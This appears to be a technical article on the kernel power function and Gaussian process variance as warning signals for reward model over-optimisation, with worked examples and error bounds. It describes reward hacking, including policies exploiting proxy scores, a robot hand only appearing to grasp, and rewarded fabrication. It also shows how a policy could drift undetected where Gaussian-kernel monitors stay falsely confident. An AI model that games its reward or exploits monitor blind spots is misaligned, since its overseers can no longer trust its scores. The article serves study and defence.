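# Kernel power function and Gaussian process variance as warning signals for reward model over-optimisation

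## Background on learned rewards, over-optimisation and kernels

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. It is trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, and developers use its scores in place of human judgement when they train a language model further to produce high-scoring responses. The scores are trustworthy only for responses similar to those that people compared. Optimisation can raise the score by producing responses unlike anything in the comparison data, where a high score may be an error. The kernel power function, from approximation theory, and the variance of a Gaussian process, from statistics, are closely related measures of how far off a prediction could be at a particular input, based on where the training inputs lie. They are therefore candidate warning signals for such errors.

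### Learning a score from comparisons

The raw data are triples: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a person preferred, and a response y⁻ that the person rejected. Nobody supplies a number. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual rewriting, which sets pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) so that the score r can take any value, positive or negative:

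P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two items have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. When the scores differ by 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring item about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%.

The network itself is normally a language model with one small addition, a linear layer that turns the final hidden state into a single number r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises a loss that *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) writes as

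L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))].

If the network already scores the preferred response far above the other, the loss on that pair is near zero and the pair barely changes the weights. If the network scores the wrong response higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The loss also involves only responses that somebody collected and compared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the reward function is fitted to make comparisons but then used to train an agent, and a function that compares well can still produce a poor agent.

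### Optimising against the score

A policy is a language model regarded as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. Most implementations subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, and so maximise

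E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] and y comes from π.

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. For example, if the trained policy produces only outputs from a set that had a 1% probability under the starting policy, and keeps their relative proportions, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

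Best-of-N draws N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without changing the model's weights. This also produces a new policy, which moves further from the starting one as N grows. Many papers give the KL divergence between them as log N − (N−1)/N, or 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and not the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is a good approximation when no single response is likely to appear twice among the N draws, which is plausible for long free-form answers but much less so for yes-or-no answers.

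### The gold-model experiment

Over-optimisation means that further optimisation raises the proxy reward, the learned score being optimised, while the gold reward, the score treated as the truth, falls. Observing it requires gold scores at many points along a training run, and that many human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, to produce 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held out a tenth of these for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy, by RL or best-of-N, and recorded both scores throughout. In most of the RL runs they set the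 KL penalty to zero, so no explicit penalty discouraged the policy from moving away from its starting point.

The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. The gold reward fitted one of two curves in d = √KL, depending on the method. The first row below gives the fitted curves, with the starting policy's reward set to 0. The other rows follow from the first by calculus. The constants α and β take different values in the two columns, and this β is not the penalty weight above.

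| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold reward R(d) | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Here α is roughly the rate at which early optimisation raises the true reward, and β is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses this gain. The RL form cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They proposed the best-of-N form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still held at N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

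Larger proxies had smaller β, and the trend was smooth and roughly logarithmic. More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same point, so a given number of nats represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

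These curves were the first measurements of over-optimisation, and they describe models of the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL form to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and the RL form had half the error of a quadratic fit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the dependence on data, which the 2022 experiment had left vague. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. Their theory predicts that the achievable gold reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. If the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the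 achievable gold reward by only about a tenth. In the experiments, √log M fits far better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, however, it fits about as well as log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact exponent is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly.

The fall in gold reward is not inevitable either. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small open models with RL under an ordinary KL penalty, and found that between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Yet gold reward mostly levelled off, and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this small drop to the penalty. By the definition above, the gap widened with very little over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple reason why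 the gold reward curve can take different shapes. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it is wrong everywhere but still ranks every response correctly, so best-of-N does no harm at any N. An error matters when it is larger for the responses that optimisation favours. At the other extreme, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that output only a scalar score was over-optimised within 200 RL steps in every round, even though fresh data had corrected it between rounds.

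### Three sources of reward error

A proxy can be wrong about a response because it had too little training data near that response, because the labels were noisy, or because the labels were wrong in a consistent direction. These causes need different remedies, and a measure that detects one may miss the others.

Too little data produces epistemic uncertainty, which more labels in the right place would remove. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. The proxy then scores longer answers higher without limit, even at lengths the comparisons did not cover. They expect such failures outside the training distribution to cause most of the β term, and hence most of the fall in gold reward. They did not measure this, but the design of their experiment supports it. The gold reward fell even though their labels always agreed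 with the gold model and so contained no noise or bias. The remaining explanations are missing data and the inability of a small proxy to represent a much larger gold model.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish errors caused by missing data from errors caused by the proxy's own limits. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the prompts rarely included unanswerable questions. When they asked their starting models about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, a proxy built on the Qwen3 model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of ignorance. Missing data is a likely cause, but a proxy with 1.7 billion parameters may also lack the knowledge to tell a real company from an invented one, however many comparisons it is trained on.

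Labels are noisy because two people may disagree about the same pair, or one person may answer differently on different days. This noise is aleatoric uncertainty, and the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for it by giving the probability of each preference. Noise that reaches the proxy's scores does cause a problem under optimisation, but a milder one. Take a proxy equal to the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward then rises with the proxy reward at the rate Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, a response that the proxy puts 2 points above average is on average 1 point above. Selecting harder on the proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, so noise of this simple kind cannot produce the downturn. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, 33.6% of them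 were reversed, but the peak gold reward still grew with the amount of data in the same general way, with a somewhat looser fit.

Labels can also be systematically wrong, because people may prefer a response that looks right over one that is right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to only appear to grasp a ball, because the evaluator couldn't tell the difference from their viewpoint. Collecting more labels from the same people in the same way makes the reward model more confident in the mistake. Gold-model experiments can't measure this source of error because their labels are correct by construction.

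The power function and the Gaussian process variance address the first source, because they measure how much the training data determine the score at a given response. They cannot detect when the reward model has learned the wrong thing from plentiful data.

### A curve through a few points

In a simple picture, responses lie along a horizontal axis, with similar ones close together, and the vertical axis shows reward. Three dots mark responses whose reward is known. The task is to draw a curve through the dots to estimate the reward everywhere else. Many curves pass through all three dots, so choosing one requires some principle.

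A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, and so how much a label at one tells us about the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. To qualify as a kernel, k must be symmetric, and the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must be non-negative for any inputs xᵢ and any coefficients cᵢ (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*).

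Each kernel has an associated family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). With the squared-exponential kernel, the function k(·, xᵢ) is a bump centred at xᵢ. The RKHS contains every weighted sum of such bumps, f = Σ aᵢk(·, xᵢ), along with the limits of such sums. Its norm ‖f‖ measures how large or rough a function is, and for a weighted sum ‖f‖² = ΣΣ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Suppose that γ = 1 and a curve must pass through two points with rewards of 1 and 2. If the points are one unit apart, the smallest possible norm is 2.0. If they are a tenth of a unit apart, it rises to 7.2 because the curve must climb more steeply. One way to choose among the curves that pass through all the data points is to take the one with the smallest norm.

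A Gaussian process leads to the same curve. It is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. The posterior mean is the average of the random curves that pass through every data point. Kanagawa and colleagues show that it is the RKHS curve of least norm through those points, provided the process has mean zero before any data are seen. The two approaches make slightly different assumptions about the true function, however. When the RKHS has infinite dimension, the random curves are almost surely too rough to belong to it, even though the posterior mean does.

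Both routes end in one formula:

m(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y.

- x is the input whose reward one wants to predict. For a reward model it stands for a prompt and a response together.
- X is the list of the n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and y is the column of their n labels.
- k(x, X) is a row of n numbers, the similarities between x and each training input.
- K is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs themselves, with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. K⁻¹ is its inverse, which exists for the squared-exponential kernel as long as no input appears twice.

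The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the labels. The factor K⁻¹ corrects for overlap between training inputs, so two nearly identical inputs do not count as independent evidence.

A simple example, again with γ = 1, has two points, with a reward of 1 at position 0 and a reward of 2 at position 1. The off-diagonal entries of K are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and K⁻¹y is about (0.31, 1.89). The formula returns 1 at position 0 and 2 at position 1, as it must. Halfway between them, both similarities are 0.78 and the prediction is 1.71. At position 3, both similarities are close to 0, so the prediction is only 0.03.

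That last figure is the value assumed before any data arrived, which the formula returns when it has no relevant data, so it is not evidence of a poor response. A neural reward model has no such default, and in the example of answer length its score keeps rising where the data run out. The formula also assumes exact numerical labels, which comparisons do not provide. In both kinds of model, the predicted reward does not show how much evidence supports it. The spread of the bundle of curves does show this, because it is zero at the dots and widens away from them. The posterior variance is the square of that spread, and with exact labels the spread equals the power function.

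## Computing the power function and reading its guarantee

When the labels are exact, the spread of the curves at an input x is the power function P(x). Its square is

P(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x),

where k(X, x) is the row k(x, X) turned into a column, and the other symbols are those of the prediction formula. The term k(x, x) is the variance at x before any data arrive, and for the squared-exponential kernel it equals 1. The subtracted term is the part of that variance that the training inputs remove, so it is large when x resembles them. Factorising K takes on the order of n³ operations, once, and each new x then costs about n² more. With 100,000 training inputs, K alone would fill 80 gigabytes in double precision, so the direct calculation suits small problems.

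This small example uses the squared-exponential kernel in the form k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), with length scale ℓ = 1 (the same as γ = √2 in the earlier formula). The training points are 0 and 1, and their similarity is e^(−1/2), or 0.607. At x = 2, the similarities to the two training points are 0.135 and 0.607. Multiplying K⁻¹ by this pair gives the weights −0.37 and 0.83, so P(2)² = 1 − (−0.37 × 0.135 + 0.83 × 0.607) = 0.547 and P(2) = 0.739. The same steps give P(0.5) = 0.175, halfway between the training points, and P(4) = 0.9999.

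### The largest error a function can produce

The formula comes from the inner product of the RKHS, which extends the norm to pairs of functions. For two weighted sums of bumps, f = Σ aᵢk(·, uᵢ) and g = Σ bⱼk(·, vⱼ), the inner product is ⟨f, g⟩ = ΣΣ aᵢbⱼk(uᵢ, vⱼ), so ⟨f, f⟩ = ‖f‖². If g is the single bump k(·, x), the double sum reduces to Σ aᵢk(uᵢ, x), which is f(x). The value of f at x therefore equals the inner product of f with the bump centred at x, which is called the reproducing property.

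Suppose the true reward is a function f in the RKHS and the labels are its exact values. The prediction error at x then follows in four steps.

1. The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, m(x) = Σ wᵢf(xᵢ), with weights w = K⁻¹k(X, x).
2. By the reproducing property, f(x) − m(x) = ⟨f, r⟩, where r = k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ).
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |⟨f, r⟩| ≤ ‖f‖·‖r‖.
4. Expanding the norm gives ‖r‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, X)w + wᵀKw. Substituting the weights from step 1 turns this into k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x), which is P(x)².

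Hence

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·P(x).

*Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) cites this inequality from a textbook by Wendland, the usual reference for it. *Interpolation with the polynomial kernels* (2022) points out that the bound has two separate factors. The norm ‖f‖ depends on the unknown function, while P(x) depends only on the training inputs and the kernel.

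The factor P(x) cannot be made smaller, because the function r/‖r‖ has norm 1 and its error at x is exactly P(x). This function is also zero at every training point, since the weights make r orthogonal to every bump k(·, xᵢ). So P(x) is the largest value at x that a function of norm 1 can take if it is zero at every training point. Adding such a function to the true reward would change the reward at x but leave every training label unchanged, so no fit to those labels could reveal the change.

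Suppose both training points have label 1 and the true function has norm at most 2.

| Position x | Prediction m(x) | P(x) | Largest error, 2P(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.389 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.739 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 2.00 |

Points 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the nearest training point, but P is more than twice as large at 1.5 because the data lie on only one side of it. The guarantee at x = 4 is uninformative. Under this kernel, a function of norm 2 can never exceed 2 in absolute value, even without data, so the two labels add almost nothing there.

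Replacing ‖f‖ with ‖f − m‖ makes the bound sharper, and *A probabilistic Taylor expansion with Gaussian processes* (2021) gives this form as an intermediate step. Since m is the orthogonal projection of f onto the functions that the data determine, ‖f − m‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖m‖². With two labels of 1 and an assumed norm of at most 2, ‖m‖² is 1.24, so ‖f − m‖ is at most √(4 − 1.24) = 1.66 and the error at x = 2 is at most 1.23 instead of 1.48. Labels can also reveal that the assumed norm is too small. If they were 1 and 2, for example, every function through them would have a norm of at least 2.02, so the assumption would be false. However, no set of labels can confirm that the assumed norm is large enough, and nobody knows the norm of a human reward function in advance.

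### The same quantity as a distance

A geometric argument reaches the same formula without mentioning an error. Each function k(·, xᵢ) is a point in the RKHS, and all the weighted sums of these n functions form a flat subspace, their span. The squared distance from k(·, x) to the weighted sum with coefficients c is

‖k(·, x) − Σ cᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, X)c + cᵀKc.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives Kc = k(X, x), so the best coefficients are K⁻¹k(X, x), the same weights as before. With these coefficients, the squared distance is P(x)², so P(x) is the shortest distance between the kernel function at x and the span of the kernel functions at the training points. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) uses this geometric interpretation to connect the posterior variance with the interpolation error.

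The geometric picture makes several facts obvious that would take some algebra to prove from the formula. A new training point enlarges the span, so it can only lower P(x) or leave it unchanged. The span contains the zero function, so P(x) never exceeds √k(x, x), its value before any data. Interpolation uses the closest point in the span, so any other weighting of the same labels has a worst-case error at x at least as large.

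### The same quantity as a standard deviation

If we replace the fixed function f with a random function F, a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k, the expected squared value of F(x) − Σ cᵢF(xᵢ) is k(x, x) − 2k(x, X)c + cᵀKc, because k(x, x′) is the covariance of F(x) and F(x′). This is the same expression as the squared distance, so the same coefficients minimise it and the minimum is again P(x)². The error of this best weighted sum is uncorrelated with every F(xᵢ). Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, the error is also independent of every F(xᵢ), so learning the labels does not change its variance. The posterior variance is therefore P(x)², and the posterior standard deviation is P(x).

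Kanagawa and colleagues prove a more general theorem that includes this result. It applies to any quantity that depends linearly on a function and is bounded over RKHS functions of norm at most 1, such as the function's value at a point, its integral, or the error in interpolating it. The root mean square of such a quantity over a Gaussian process equals its largest absolute value over those RKHS functions.

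The average over random draws equals the maximum over a set of RKHS functions because the draws are usually too rough to belong to the RKHS. A typical draw therefore strays about as far as the worst of the smoother functions in the RKHS. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*, illustrate this with a plot of the band m(x) ± P(x). The functions of norm 1 stay inside the band everywhere, while random draws from the process are inside it over about 68% of their length, as expected when the band extends one standard deviation to each side.

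The same interval, m(x) ± 2P(x), therefore supports two different statements. If the true function has a norm of at most 2, the interval contains its value at every x. If the true function is a draw from the Gaussian process, the interval contains its value at any given x with a probability of about 95%. Even with a perfectly chosen prior, the true value would then fall outside the interval for about 50 of 1,000 candidate responses on average.

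That difference matters when a policy searches for high predictions. A Gaussian process interval remains valid under such a search if the prior is right, because the posterior already accounts for all the data that guided the search. But its 95% coverage is an average over the reward functions the prior could have produced. Human preferences provide only one reward function, and the prediction errors for that function could be concentrated among the high-scoring responses. The worst-case bound also covers this case if the assumed norm is large enough.

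The kernel's scale also affects the two readings differently. Multiplying k by 4 doubles both P(x) and the posterior standard deviation, but it halves every RKHS norm, so the worst-case bound ‖f‖·P(x) stays the same. Both readings still require an assumption about the size of the function, which the user makes by choosing the kernel's scale for the Gaussian process or the norm for the worst-case bound.

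### Noisy labels

Human labels are not exact. If each label equals f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the posterior variance becomes

V(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x),

where I is the identity matrix, so the only change is that σ² joins each diagonal entry of K. With σ² = 0.25 in the two-point example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.43 at x = 0, 0.40 at x = 0.5, 0.82 at x = 2 and still 0.9999 at x = 4. It is no longer zero at a training point. It is even a little lower halfway between the two than at either one, because two noisy labels at a moderate distance can determine a value better than one noisy label on the spot.

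V(x) is the epistemic part of the uncertainty and σ² the aleatoric part. If n people label a single response and k(x, x) = 1, the formula reduces to V = σ²/(n + σ²). Ten labels reduce the standard deviation √V to 0.16, and more labels bring it arbitrarily close to zero, but the noise in each new label still has variance σ².

The worst-case reading also survives, for a larger set of functions. Kanagawa and colleagues proved it in their 2018 review and believed it to be new, although the noise-free version was old. They define an enlarged kernel kᵟ(x, x′), equal to k(x, x′) for distinct inputs and to k(x, x) + σ² when the inputs coincide. Every function in its RKHS has the form g = f + η, where f is in the original RKHS and η is a collection of isolated spikes that represent the noise. For distinct training inputs, and any x that is not one of them,

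V(x) + σ² = (the largest error at x over all g of norm at most 1)²,

where the error is the difference between g(x) and the prediction from the values g(x₁), …, g(xₙ).

The proof is the earlier expansion of ‖r‖² with the enlarged kernel in place of k. The extra σ² appears because g(x) includes its own spike, η(x), which cannot be predicted from the spikes at other points. If we count only the error in f(x), the same calculation gives V(x) alone. At x = 0.5 in the example, the worst-case error is √(0.161 + 0.25) = 0.64 for a new noisy label and √0.161 = 0.40 for the underlying function.

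This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the norm has to cover both the function and the noise. The noise in n labels has a squared norm of Σ(noiseᵢ/σ)², which is about n for Gaussian noise with variance σ². With 100,000 labels, the noise alone would have a norm of about 316, and a bound of 316√V(x) is usually too loose to be useful. Practical error bounds for noisy data keep √V(x) but use a different multiplier. They rely on the tendency of independent errors to cancel, so they hold with high probability rather than certainty.

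### Properties that matter for a warning signal

The formula for P(x) does not use the labels. Reversing the sign of every label would reverse the sign of every prediction but leave P unchanged. A team can therefore compute P before collecting any labels, and experimenters use it to choose which inputs to label. The drawback is that P does not respond to surprising labels. If two nearly identical responses received very different scores, that would suggest that the reward changes quickly in that region and that interpolation there is less trustworthy, but P would stay the same as long as the kernel did. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that intervals of this kind are miscalibrated unless the kernel suits the function, and recommend choosing the kernel's settings by how well they explain the labels, which lets the labels affect the uncertainty indirectly.

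P is zero at noise-free training inputs, where the prediction reproduces the label. The noise-free formula describes reward model training data poorly, because it would assign complete certainty to a response that one annotator had judged once, perhaps wrongly. The noisy version is therefore the natural choice.

Far from the data, P levels off. The squared-exponential kernel is stationary, which means it depends only on the difference between two inputs, so k(x, x) is the same everywhere. As x moves away from the data, its similarity to every training point falls to zero, P(x) rises to √k(x, x), and the prediction returns to the prior mean, which is zero here. In the example, P has nearly reached this limit by x = 4, so its value is practically the same at x = 4 and x = 40. A monitor based on this kernel would detect that a policy had left the training data, but could not measure how much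 further it went.

Since only differences between rewards matter, the error in a difference is often more relevant than the error in a score. We can compute a standard deviation for a difference, as for any linear measurement; *Kernel-based Approximation Methods for Generalized Interpolations* (2017) treats the general form. For two inputs, the variance of the predicted difference is P(x)² + P(x′)² minus twice their posterior covariance. The scores at x = 4 and x = 4.1 are each uncertain by about 1.0, but their difference is uncertain by only 0.10, because the function behaves nearly the same way at both points. The difference between x = 4 and the well-covered x = 0.5 is uncertain by 1.02. So a comparison between two similar responses can be reliable even when P is large at both, but a comparison between an unfamiliar response and a familiar one has all the uncertainty of the unfamiliar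 one.

### How quickly P falls as data accumulate

How small P becomes over a whole region depends on the largest gap in the data. The fill distance h measures this gap as the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point. For training points 0 and 1, h is 0.5 over the interval from 0 to 1, and 3 over the interval from 0 to 4. A policy that moves outside the original region therefore increases the relevant fill distance even though the data have not changed.

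How fast P falls with h depends on the smoothness of the kernel. In the Matérn family of kernels, a parameter ν controls smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖/ℓ), and draws from the Gaussian process are continuous but have no derivative anywhere. At ν = 3/2 they have one derivative, and as ν grows the kernel approaches the squared-exponential. For a Matérn kernel, P(x) is at most a constant times h^ν once h is small enough. The version Kanagawa and colleagues prove depends only on gaps in the data within a fixed distance of x, so data farther away need not be dense.

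For n points on a regular grid in d dimensions, h shrinks like n^(−1/d), so P shrinks like n^(−ν/d). According to *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021), no other placement of the points or method of approximation achieves a faster rate for functions of that smoothness.

Halving P takes exponentially more points as the dimension grows. With ν = 3/2, it takes about 1.6 times as many points in one dimension, 100 times as many in ten dimensions and 10²⁰ times as many in a hundred. Language models usually represent text as vectors with thousands of dimensions, so the points can cover the space usefully only if the responses that matter stay close to a much smaller set of directions, or if the reward is much smoother than these kernels require.

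The rate is much faster for smoother kernels. With the squared-exponential kernel, the posterior variance falls at least as fast as exp(−c/h) for some constant c. On the interval from −1 to 1, *Approximation in Hilbert spaces of the Gaussian and related analytic kernels* (2022) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the worst-case error, with dominant factor 1/√(n!), which is about 0.0005 for ten points. The rate improves because a smoother kernel has fewer functions in its RKHS, so the worst-case error over them is smaller. This relies on assuming that the true function is one of them, since P gives no error bound for functions outside the RKHS.

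The squared-exponential kernel makes a particularly strong assumption. Its functions are analytic, so a function's values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Labels in one small region can therefore reduce P far outside it. The table below gives P at x = 2 as the number of exact labels between 0 and 1 increases, with ℓ = 1 for both kernels.

| Evenly spaced labels from 0 to 1 | P(2), squared-exponential | P(2), Matérn with ν = 1/2 |
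| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.739 | 0.930 |
| 3 | 0.567 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.930 |

Adding labels inside the interval leaves x = 2 one unit from the nearest data, and with the Matérn kernel it does not reduce P there, but with the squared-exponential kernel P falls by about two-thirds. This lower P is reliable only if the labels are exact. In the three-label case the weights on the labels are 1.13, −2.72 and 2.32, so an error of 0.1 in the middle label would move the prediction at x = 2 by 0.27.

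Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, prove that P can be close to zero far from the labels under the Gaussian (squared-exponential) kernel. For n exact labels in an interval of length L, P² is at most 2(√2·L/ℓ)²ⁿ/n! throughout the interval, wherever in it the labels lie. On the interval from 0 to 4 with ℓ = 1, if 120 labels all lie between 0 and 1, P(4) is at most about 10⁻⁹. In two or more dimensions their rate requires the data to contain a grid, but P still tends to zero everywhere once the training points become dense in any small region. This remains true with noisy labels, though the theorem then gives no rate. Re-estimating the length scale doesn't solve the problem, because a shorter length scale slows the fall in P both inside and outside the data.

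This failure could hide over-optimisation. A policy could drift to responses unlike any in the comparison data while P stayed low because the data were plentiful elsewhere. There is also little reason to believe that human preference is analytic, since changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Matérn kernels avoid this failure. Karvonen and Oates show that P(x) is at least a constant times δ^ν for δ up to 1, where δ is the distance from x to the nearest training point, however much data there is elsewhere. They recommend ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as a default, though they grant that the squared-exponential kernel often works well in practice.

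Very small values of P also cause numerical problems. After x joins the training set, the condition number of K, which measures how much a matrix calculation can magnify rounding errors, is at least k(x, x)/P(x)². In one of Karvonen and Oates's examples, the condition number passed 10¹⁶, about the limit of double precision, with only eight equally spaced points. Libraries work around this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of K, by default 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch. This is mathematically equivalent to treating the labels as noisy. With the GPyTorch default, the computed standard deviation at an isolated training point is about 0.001 instead of zero.

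One useful exception to the squared-exponential kernel's overconfidence is that uncertainty remains in directions in which the training data never varied. If all the training points lie on a flat surface within a higher-dimensional space, such as a plane in three dimensions, P stays above a positive floor at every point off the surface, however many training points there are.

Polynomial kernels are more extreme than the squared-exponential because their functions have only finitely many coefficients. Once exact labels determine all the coefficients, P is zero at any distance from the data. For the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ in d dimensions, the simplest case, d exact labels in independent directions are enough. Noise keeps the standard deviation positive. Because the linear kernel isn't stationary, its standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the origin along any uncertain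 direction, whereas a stationary kernel's would level off.

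## Computing the same quantity for a neural reward model

Choosing a kernel for raw text is difficult, but a trained reward model turns each prompt and response into a vector, the embedding z at its last layer. The model's score is linear in z, r(x, y) = θᵀz, where θ now denotes only the last layer's weights. The simplest way to extend the power function to a neural network is therefore to keep the embedding fixed and calculate how well the training data determine θ.

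1. Freeze the trained reward model, so that its embeddings no longer change.
2. Run it over the training data once and record each embedding, a vector of d numbers.
3. Form the d × d matrix A = λI + Σ zzᵀ, summing over the training embeddings. The constant λ > 0 makes A invertible.
4. Compute A⁻¹ and store it.
5. For each new response, compute u = √(zᵀA⁻¹z).

The result, u, is the last-layer uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues took it from research on neural bandits (algorithms that use a neural network to choose among options and learn from the results) and applied it to over-optimisation in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They reason that pretraining on huge amounts of text makes the embedding generally useful, but only the comparisons determine θ, so a shortage of comparisons should appear as uncertainty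 about θ. They cite experiments in which retraining only a network's last layer, on a small dataset free of some spurious correlation, made the network much more robust to that correlation. Such results suggest that embeddings often contain more useful information than the last layer uses, but they don't rule out gaps in the embedding. If the network maps a correct proof and a subtly wrong one to nearly the same vector, u will be nearly the same for both.

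A has d perpendicular eigenvectors vⱼ, and splitting z along them makes u easier to interpret:

u² = Σⱼ (vⱼ·z)²/(λ + sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the squared components of the training embeddings along vⱼ. With λ = 1, a step of length 1 adds 0.0001 to u² along a direction where sⱼ = 9,999, and adds 1 along a direction in which the training embeddings have no component at all.

### The Gaussian process behind the formula

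Write Z for the table with one training embedding in each row. A standard matrix identity gives

λzᵀA⁻¹z = zᵀz − zᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹Zz.

Because ZZᵀ is the kernel matrix K for the linear kernel k(z, z′) = zᵀz′, the right-hand side is the noisy posterior variance V from the previous section, with noise variance λ. So √λ·u is a Gaussian process posterior standard deviation. If we divide the kernel by λ and set the noise variance to 1, the standard deviation is u. As λ shrinks to zero, λu² tends to P(x)² for the linear kernel, which is the squared distance from z to the span of the training embeddings.

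The left-hand side of the identity needs only a d × d matrix, whose size doesn't grow with the data, while the right-hand side needs the n × n matrix K. With d = 4,096, typical for a model of about 8 billion parameters, A⁻¹ takes 134 megabytes in double precision, and computing u for a new response takes on the order of d², or 17 million, multiplications. Passing a single token through such a model takes around 16 billion operations, so once the reward model has scored the response, computing u adds very little work. Building A takes about nd² operations and inverting it takes about d³, but each is done only once.

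Papers on reward models seldom call this quantity the "power function". Zhang and colleagues call it the width of a confidence interval, up to a multiplier. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, computes it as the posterior standard deviation of a Bayesian linear head. Work on detecting unfamiliar inputs uses the Mahalanobis distance. When λ = 0, √n·u is the Mahalanobis distance from z to the origin, with the average of zzᵀ as the covariance matrix. The more common version first subtracts the mean training embedding from every vector, so its values differ somewhat.

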